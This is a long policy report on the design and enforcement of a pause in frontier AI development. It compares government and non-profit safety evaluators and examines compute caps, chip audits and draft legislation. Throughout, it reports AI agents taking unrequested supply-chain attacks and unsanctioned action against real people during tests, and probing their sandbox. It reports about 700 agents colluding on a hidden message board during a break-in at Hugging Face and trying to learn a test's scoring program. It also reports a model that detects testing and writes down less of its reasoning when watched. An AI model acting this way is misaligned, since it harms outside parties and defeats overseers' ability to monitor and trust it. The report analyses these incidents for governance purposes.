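American retaliation does not always make a country give in. Canada matched the American tariffs, and its prime minister, Mark Carney, said that the talks had failed partly because Washington wanted to restrict Canada's trade with other countries. But holding out does not necessarily change American policy. Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers achieve most when they pick narrow issues and avoid direct confrontation. If she is right, joint testing and incident reporting are better options than trying to force an American pause.

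### If Britain paused alone

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored service four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. Italy won changes to the product, but OpenAI's research in California continued during the block.

Suppose that in January 2027 Britain went much further and banned the training, sale and use of more capable models in the country for one year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably withhold their new models from British customers, since disobeying would put their existing British sales at risk. Most businesses would obey the ban, but some people would get around it by disguising their location or downloading open-weight models from abroad.

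A British training ban would affect Google DeepMind's London researchers most. Google could offer them jobs in California or give their projects to American colleagues, which would delay the work, perhaps by months if many refused to move. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep training in American data centres with hardly any interruption, and a company that rented computers in Britain could rent them elsewhere.

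By the end of the year, the world's most capable models would be about as good as they would have been anyway, apart from any delay at Google. British companies would be using year-old models, while criminals abroad could use newer ones to find weaknesses in British systems. Parliament would need to exempt the AI Security Institute and people defending important networks. Even then, developers might refuse to share their new models with a country where they could not sell them.

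Britain could avoid most of these drawbacks by passing the law now and bringing it into force only once the United States and China adopt matching limits. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to lead on a global AI agreement. Such a law would make Britain's offer credible, but the United States and China would decide whether the pause starts.

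## How do governments compare with existing AI safety organisations?

Britain has little frontier AI development to pause, but its government employs many of the people who test frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself in a job advert as the best-resourced public-interest research team working on AI security. Small non-profits and the companies that build advanced AI employ many of the other researchers who study its dangers. A government that wanted to pause or steer AI would have to decide how much of this work to do itself.

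Some of the non-profits examine AI systems directly. METR, in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Apollo Research, in London, tests whether models deceive the people they work for. Redwood Research studies AI control, methods for getting useful work from a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm.

Other organisations mainly try to change policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did technical research for two decades and now mostly argues for an international halt. The Future of Life Institute campaigns and gives grants, and PauseAI, founded in Utrecht in 2023, organises protests and lobbies politicians.

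### Money, staff and access

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million to give to outside researchers. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million over an unspecified number of years, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

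The American equivalent of AISI is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which by October had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. On paper, CAISSI has good access. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have signed testing agreements, following Anthropic and OpenAI, which signed in 2024. The new agreements cover testing before release, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

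The money column mixes yearly budgets with one-off gifts, so it gives only a sense of scale.

| Organisation | Money | Staff | Access to unreleased frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year, or $80–90 million | Over 100 technical staff | Yes, if the company agrees |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | A small team with no permanent director | Yes, under voluntary agreements with five companies |
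| METR | About $17 million in grants announced in 2024 | Dozens | Yes, if the company agrees |
| MIRI | $6 million sought in its 2025 fundraiser | Dozens | No regular access |
| Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth over $600 million on paper, given in 2021 | Dozens | No regular access |
| PauseAI | Mostly small donations and grants | Mostly volunteers | None |
| Anthropic, for scale | 1% of revenue would be about $670 million a year | Thousands | Builds them |

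Apollo and Redwood are also small, with dozens of staff at most.

The last row uses revenue because a developer's safety spending is hard to isolate. The same research often makes a model both safer and more useful, and a company can count it either way. Promises about safety spending are also hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team the next year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. If Anthropic spent 1% of its revenue on safety, it would be spending roughly eight times AISI's regular budget.

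### AISI's cyber tests

AISI tests hacking ability in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag exercise, an AI agent has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. On a cyber range, a simulated network, the agent has to link many steps into a complete attack. The 32-step attack on a corporate network that Mythos sometimes completed was a cyber range test.

Early in 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on two of its cyber ranges. By spring, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the simulated attacks from start to finish. AISI also found that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the newest models had exceeded its earlier trend.

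AISI then compared open-weight models with closed ones and found that, through most of 2025, open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released six to ten months earlier. For two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the gap was only four to seven months. This is better evidence than a chief executive's estimate of how far China is behind, but it covers only hacking and only models that developers have already released.

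Companies gave AISI more access than the public gets. For its September study of GPT-6 Astra, AISI had a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web. It tested in a full simulation whether the model would attack systems outside its assignment. Astra carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester with only the public product would have had to get past the classifiers first, and might never have seen this behaviour.

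These tests are difficult to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a model look more skilled than it is. It also found that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A government budget therefore directly improves the results, because a tester with little money for computing is likely to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

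AISI has had accidents despite its government budget. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, its AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident. In a separate experiment in April, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and tried to stop it from finding out where it was running. The agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of a staff member and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

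To its credit, AISI published both results itself and tightened its security. But a state that wants to inspect dangerous models has to run them somewhere, and AISI made the same kind of mistake as the companies it tests.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

On 26 August 2026, METR published its main case of the year, a brief independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together during the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR found that they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

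METR also questioned the simplest account of the break-in, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. That would make a repeat harder to prevent, because every test has some method of scoring that an agent could look for, even if the company locks away the answer key.

Much of the evidence belonged to OpenAI, and METR had no legal right to see it, so the investigation depended on OpenAI's consent. A less willing company could have refused.

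METR published about six weeks after the break-in. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, can demand records by subpoena, but its final reports typically take a year or more. AI changes so fast that a report that late might describe systems nobody still uses. An AI investigator with METR's speed and the board's legal powers would be better than either, but the United States does not have one.

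### Would a committed state dwarf the safety field?

A committed government can clearly outspend existing AI safety organisations. The £120 million that Britain added in one announcement is more than 25 times what MIRI tried to raise in 2025. But not every government spends on this scale. CAISSI's yearly budget is closer to MIRI's fundraising target than to AISI's budget, and is less than Anthropic earns in an hour and a half.

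Governments have an even larger advantage in their power to compel companies. AISI and CAISI cannot force a company to hand over a model, but other parts of government can restrict one, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. No non-profit has comparable power. Only a government could require every developer to answer the same questions in the same form, and the companies have reason to want this. OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that pausing training in September came at "a real competitive cost."

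Governments can also read classified intelligence and use diplomats to make commitments to other countries. Non-profits can do neither, although they can sign up foreign scientists. In 2026 AISI reached agreements with Germany and Australia, and it tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, jointly with CAISI.

Technical skill is more evenly spread. To measure how long a task a model can complete, AISI follows a method that METR introduced in 2025. Redwood helped found the field of AI control in 2023, and AISI now has a software library for control experiments and a team that attacks AI companies' monitoring systems. In both cases a small group developed the idea and a government then applied it on a larger scale. AISI also pays for outside expertise. Its Alignment Project raised £27 million from AISI and other funders, and chose 60 projects for its first grants.

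Most of AISI's leaders came from other organisations. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Money helps a state recruit such people, but there are few of them. A sudden expansion of government testing would probably draw many from the same non-profits and companies, so the state would gain expertise faster than the world as a whole.

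Governments can forbid something quickly, as Lutnick's letter showed, but they are slow to build expertise. CAISSI hired a director in April and lost him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has been running the centre since.

### Who can evaluators afford to offend?

The companies can influence METR and Apollo by withholding access. Amodei and Altman both promote independent evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that their companies can limit what evaluators see and stop using them. METR has said it does not take payment from companies for evaluating their models, which removes one reason to be lenient, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator that published a harsh report might still find it harder to get access to a company's next model.

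The voluntary accord that Trump and the companies signed in September could make this problem more common. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent compliance review board to meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor hired by the company it examines has a commercial reason to keep its client happy. Financial auditors face the same conflict, but the law requires most large companies to be audited, so a client can change auditors but cannot go without one. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports requiring audits of all frontier developers, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

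Government institutes are less exposed to influence from AI companies, but not free of it. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for their models, which is up to three times AISI's yearly funding. The lab is separate from AISI, but both belong to the government that would have to restrict those companies in a pause.

Politicians are the greater danger to the institutes' independence. Officials recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move might give the centre more influence and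 money, but it would put the people who test models closer to a president who wants American AI to advance quickly.

CAISSI has also stopped publishing its safety findings, and Congress began asking why in August. Officials can still use unpublished results, but the public cannot tell whether a model did badly or whether anybody acted on the findings. The NSA's classified benchmark has the same problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error.

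Liu would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, do the checking. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their government contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. This is a sensible way to check secret tests, though they still depend on the Defense Department, their main customer.

Britain's institute has also changed with its government's priorities. In 2025 ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI). GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes new work with the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory, and a new team on criminal misuse. But AISI continued to study loss of control, and its findings on Astra and on its own accident are unflattering to the industry and to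 itself. Publishing such results gives the public a reason to believe the institute when it calls a model safe.

Campaign groups don't need access to models or a minister's approval, so they can say things an evaluator might hesitate to say. But they are already committed to a public position, so if PauseAI announced that a model was too dangerous to train, few people who oppose a pause would change their minds.

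### Why governments adopt AI and hire slowly

Few people in government have the technical skills to choose or build AI systems, and private companies usually pay people with those skills more. Software purchases go through long procedures, and the software then has to work with old computers and meet strict security rules. AI also needs well-organised data, but many government records are sensitive, scattered across agencies or still on paper.

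*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) sets out these causes and adds that officials have little incentive to try new tools, because they take the blame if a tool fails and gain little if it works. At the time, private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts. The civilian agencies that would probably oversee a pause were therefore among the slowest to adopt AI.

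Some of this evidence is out of date. Government customers can now use some of Anthropic's newest models through Amazon's cloud, for example. But AI companies still use their own models before anyone else, and Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because early users learn how to get more from the next system.

The gap would matter more during a pause. Inspectors may have to follow thousands of agents, and no one could carefully read 70,000 messages in a few days without software. AISI has built a tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine. An agency that could not use such tools would have to accept the company's summary of its own conduct.

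Waiting for a crisis before adopting AI is a poor solution. Vaintrob warns that agencies would then rush, with less time for testing and security. A rushed agency might even rely on AI systems from the company it was supposed to watch.

Political swings add to the hiring problem. The cybersecurity agency CISA shrank from about 3,300 staff in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*. The administration then proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions, but in June the homeland security secretary said he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people over about a year. CISA is still many times larger than AISI, but an expert with a good offer from an AI company will hesitate to join an employer that cuts a quarter of its workforce one year and seeks replacements the next.

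AISI is evidence that a state can do better. It began as a small group in 2023 and was designed to work "like a startup in the government." It hired 23 researchers in about four months that winter, had more than 30 by May 2024 and now has over 100 technical staff. But according to its job advert, applicants must be based in Britain and are expected in the London office at least three days a week. Some may also need the highest level of security clearance, which typically requires about five years' residence in the country. These requirements rule out many researchers in San Francisco, where much of the industry works.

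### Dividing the work

A government should concentrate on what only it can do: require companies to give access and report incidents, test models against secret information, and protect people who disclose wrongdoing. Outside groups are better placed to invent new tests and check the government's conclusions. They need legal protection too, because a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may break the company's terms of use. CSET recommends a safe harbour that would stop companies from suspending or suing researchers who do this in good faith.

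Outside groups also preserve expertise when politicians lose interest. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, recalls that Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, but at its successor in Paris in early 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone advises groups to prepare detailed policies during such periods, ready for when an accident makes governments want them. Vaintrob suggests teams of outside AI experts whom a government could borrow in a crisis. Campaigners instead try to make politicians want such plans. In December a new American group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign for a halt with a budget of at least $1 million.

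Borrowed experts cannot replace permanent staff during a pause of many months, because someone has to inspect the same companies week after week. If those inspectors came from METR or Redwood, their old employers would lose the people best able to criticise the government's work. Hiring early and training new people would reduce this problem. Congress took a small step in that direction in June, when a House committee approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A legal basis would make the centre harder for a president to abolish or reshape, but Congress would still have to vote separately to provide the money.

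## How would a pause be designed and enforced at home?

Inspectors need a rule they can check. An order to "stop making more capable models" is hard to enforce because a company improves its models in many small steps, and nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until training ends. Most proposals therefore restrict something easier to observe, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of chips used to serve customers. Few of these proposals are ready for use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has settled what pacing would mean, and that policymakers without a tested mechanism will adopt a flawed one.

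### A cap on training compute

The simplest rule caps the number of operations used to train any one model. An inspector can estimate that number from the data centre's logs or the cloud provider's bills, by multiplying the number of chips used by their working speed and by the time they ran.

A developer training a model on 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but 40% of that is a realistic speed because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Together they perform 10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so they reach 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds.

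The table extends the calculation to larger runs. The figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are rounded estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

| Training operations | Example | On 10,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 29 days | 3 days |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) | 2 months | 6 days |
| 10^26 | Reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order | 9.5 months | 29 days |
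| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) | 4 years | 5 months |

A cap of 10^25 FLOP would forbid companies from even repeating GPT-4's training run. To work as a pause, the cap would have to be close to the size of the largest training run so far, and the government would first have to make companies disclose that size.

The easiest way around a cap is to train a model up to the limit and then keep improving it under another name. The count of operations therefore has to include later refinement and the work that went into any older model whose weights the new one reuses. Distillation is harder to address because it adds ability with few operations. Better methods also make models more capable for the same number of operations.

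A cap burdens companies relatively little, which is also its main weakness, because they can keep every researcher at work and fill their chips with experiments below the limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a "software overhang", a stock of improved methods that nobody has yet used in a large run. Capabilities could jump when the government lifts the cap, and spies could steal the methods before then.

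### Reserving chips for customers

In August 2026, AI Futures Project proposed rules for everything a company does with its chips. As a stopgap, it proposed requiring all compute to serve outside customers, which would amount to a full pause on training and leave any chip without a customer idle. Engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and a company that expected the rule could generate and save training data beforehand.

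For the longer term, the group suggests that each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Inspectors would measure these shares in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour).

The 70% rule could require a very large change. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November follow-up from the same group, uses an example company that devotes 64% of its compute to capabilities and 19% to customers. A real company with those shares would have to use almost four times as much compute for customers. If there were enough demand for it, revenue would rise for a while. Otherwise, the company would have to cut prices or pay for idle chips, a serious risk for Anthropic, which has committed roughly $800 billion to computing.

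A company could evade the rule by having a friendly customer use the model to write training data, or to attempt practice problems and grade the attempts, and then send back the results. The chips running the model would count as serving an outsider while doing part of the work of training. AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use, and auditors would have to search the training data for both.

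### Publishing the safety research

Regulators would struggle to say what counts as safety research. A method for spotting a model's errors makes the model safer, but the company can also use it to train a more capable one. AI Futures Project would have auditors mainly check that the company publishes its code and results. A developer that spent the share set aside for safety on capabilities would then pay the full cost of research that its competitors could also use.

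Publication could make the research less useful, because safety researchers might avoid the company's newest methods to keep them secret, and results from older methods may not carry over. The group would let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, but auditors would see the complete records. It would start with a minimum share of 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raise the share to 25% once the arrangement was producing real safety work.

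A reluctant company could still comply by publishing papers too vague to use, so auditors would need the authority to reject them. Foreign developers can also read the papers, which is a drawback for a country that pauses alone.

### Keeping new models out of AI research

Another rule would let companies use only older models for AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months ago. A company could sell a new model immediately but could not yet use it to help build the next one. The public would see what a model can do before it starts speeding up research. The rule would also delay any tampering by a badly aligned model with its successor's training. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants from Congress is a shorter version of the same idea.

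How much companies lose under the rule depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is small, they lose little, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen have less reason to oppose the rule.

Auditors would have to see which model handled each task and decide whether the task was AI research. That decision is easy for code for a billing system or a training experiment, but harder for a program that makes all of the company's chips run faster. A developer might also use a rival's newest public model for the research, or have someone outside the company do it with the developer's own public model and bring the results back.

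Exemptions make a pause harder to enforce. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait exempts safety work and that the company decides what qualifies. A law could give that decision to an auditor, who would still have to separate safety work from the paused work it overlaps with. AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if they proved too easy to abuse.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

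A government could also directly cap the risk that a company's work leads to catastrophe. Several independent organisations would estimate this risk for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates. A company whose average exceeded the cap would have to slow down or add safeguards.

AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% monthly ceiling on each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Suppose three companies each run exactly that risk for 17 months, and the risks are independent. The chance of getting through all 51 company-months without a takeover is 0.99^51, or about 60%, so the chance of a takeover is about 40%. If the companies' models share the same flaws, the total risk would be somewhat lower, because their failures would tend to happen together.

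The group derived its 1% monthly ceiling by working backwards from a total risk of 40%. It assumed that an unrestrained race would carry a 75% risk, and that the United States, acting alone, could reduce this to 40% at best while staying ahead of China. It offers these numbers only as an illustration. Keeping the total to 1% over the same period would require a ceiling for each company of about 0.02% a month, or 1 in 5,000. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse.

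Assessors cannot measure risk as directly as an inspector can count chips. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence that a model will behave well afterwards.

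Companies may also tell assessors only what the rules require. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework for a California law that is separate from the one it uses itself. Officials could also abuse the system by pressuring assessors to mark down a company they dislike. A limit on compute is harder to abuse this way because it applies equally to every company.

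A risk ceiling has the advantage of rewarding a company for becoming safer, for example by withdrawing a model that staff have caught misbehaving. In August, AI Futures Project thought a risk ceiling would be the best system if a government could run it well. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute for now, while Amodei wanted to block models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had kept up. Lifland has the better case for an order that must work in 2027, because nobody can yet assess these risks reliably.

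OpenAI is looking for a more objective limit. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Jakub Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not propose an initial limit and acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. A developer could also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity by rewarding it for solving programming tasks.

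### How much time would the rules buy?

The available estimates come from AI Futures Project's forecasting model, and the group presents them as highly uncertain. It modelled the 70% and 25% minimums from the point at which AI can do all software engineering. It assumed that safety research would also help capabilities, enough to raise the effective capabilities share from 5% to 10%. Most of the extra time came while AI was still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when AI is more dangerous but can also do more of the safety research. The nine-month rule came closer to this preference, because progress was faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones.

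Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. The waiting periods would cause shorter delays. In Lifland's modelling, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait delays that automation by about four weeks, if companies keep up the wait throughout.

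A large cut in compute slows progress less than its size suggests. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out, so a company cut to a fifth of its research compute falls back only a few steps. A cap set as a percentage of a company's compute also weakens as the company adds chips. If Larsen and Dean's example company doubled its chips every year, 15% of them would match the compute it now devotes to capabilities after about two years.

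### Counting the chips

All of these rules fail if a company can train models on chips that nobody is monitoring. Auditors would therefore start with an inventory of chips, using purchase records, leases and electricity bills. This is easier in the United States than in most places because a few companies do the training at a limited number of very large sites.

Auditors would then compare the inventory with the company's logs. A site with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks. If the logs account for 31 million, the company has to explain the other 2.6 million, which is equivalent to about 7,700 chips running for the full two weeks. Some of those chips may be broken, new or in reserve, and the auditors can inspect them.

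In the website version of Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), the company would log every job with its user, chip type, hours and the model or data involved. Software and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Every two weeks, the company would publish the totals and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result.

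Dean and Larsen concede that this basic procedure would fail against a company under strong pressure to cheat. With extra measures, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company under a 15% cap could use 21% without being caught, and the 5% capabilities allowance in the August proposal would be smaller than the error. A full pause is simpler to check because any training job is a violation.

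A device on the data centre's network that records traffic between chips could reveal an undeclared pretraining run, because chips exchange much more data in pretraining than when they run separate copies of a model for customers. It would be worse at detecting reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes, because most of the computing goes into answering questions, much as it does when the model serves customers.

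### Auditors inside the companies

Someone has to read the logs and question the people who wrote them. Amodei compares embedded auditors to bank supervisors who work alongside bank staff, and says Anthropic has begun working with such auditors. METR has reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed employees. According to the Associated Press, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of a year earlier. A government would need figures like this to tell whether a slowdown was working.

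On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months, with access to selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

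thezvi welcomes the agreements but says that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September. They would be inadequate for a pause in any case, since OpenAI agreed to them voluntarily and the first assessments concern how models behave, not how the company divides its compute. Auditors who enforce a pause would need a legal right to enter, continuous access to the logs and permission to report directly to a government agency.

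They would also need help with the reading, because six people cannot classify every job at a company with thousands of employees. AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems as auditors and erasing their memories afterwards, which would protect the company's secrets. Human auditors would still have to check samples of the AI systems' work, which could contain mistakes.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

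A secret training run on tens of thousands of chips needs engineers to prepare the data, schedule the work and repair the failures, and any of them could report it. AI Futures Project thinks interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a compute rule if the penalties were harsh. That seems optimistic for smaller violations. A few people can mislabel a research project without the rest of the company noticing, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet. A reward would help, such as the 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers.

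Fines would have to be very large to deter cheating. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from cheating and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. The fine must then exceed $20 billion to make cheating unprofitable. That is about ten times the most that the EU could fine Anthropic under the AI Act. A better penalty would remove the gain by making the company delete the model and anything distilled from it, but this works only if nobody has copied the weights.

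Executives should also be personally liable for false reports. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the compute figures into companies' financial disclosures, where a lie can have serious legal consequences. Anthropic's delayed training run shows why this could help. Tech Trenches is scornful of the November announcement but believes the company did postpone something, because its 26 October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

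### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have each interrupted training voluntarily, so there is some evidence of what a company can stop. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and slowed its broader development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In its own account, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes a limited pause in which it stopped only the training aimed at deployment, for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

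Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after its models took unauthorised actions during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company also assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

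OpenAI paused training again in September. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The delay that Anthropic announced in November was different because no particular incident caused it. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. UA.News reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also kept selling its models, and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, in the same month that it had planned to start pretraining their successor.

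Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although some funds had to buy them because a major stock index was adding the company.

These cases are good evidence that a developer can postpone a large run for weeks, keep serving customers and find useful work for its staff, but much weaker evidence about a six-month pause that a company opposes. In every case the company chose what to stop and could decide when to resume. Rodriguez reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. A government would have to put the conditions for resuming into the order and give the decision to someone other than the company.

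Competition also limits how long a company will wait. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections. An agreement among companies to stop together would raise the antitrust problem, which Holland & Knight also considers serious. A binding order to all the companies would make a private agreement unnecessary.

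## What new law would a pause need, and would it survive in court?

A president who wanted to turn the companies' voluntary delays of 2026 into a binding pause would face two large gaps in existing law. Export controls can stop a release but not domestic training for a company's own use, and no statute clearly limits research on better training methods. The president could try the Defense Production Act, but the companies would have time to sue during a six-month pause, and they would have a good argument that Congress had never approved it.

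In 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended most evictions, relying on a 1944 law about stopping the spread of disease. The Supreme Court ended the moratorium in August 2021 because Congress had not clearly authorised a measure of such economic importance. An AI pause based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial production, would face the same objection, so a lasting pause needs a statute that directly forbids training frontier models. The statute would also have to specify who inspects data centres, how courts punish violations and what ends the pause.

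### The bill and the principles

The closest proposal to such a law is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that, according to Casar, the bill also targets recursive self-improvement and prohibits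 using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

Amodei's essay of 30 November rejects a pause, but several of its principles would let officials stop a particular project. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out all five:

- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
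- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would examine the models, and the agency could block a release, internal use or training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help improve its successors, and the agency could extend the wait.
- The agency could also block models that reach a given capability level without matching safety and security.

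| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What stops | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
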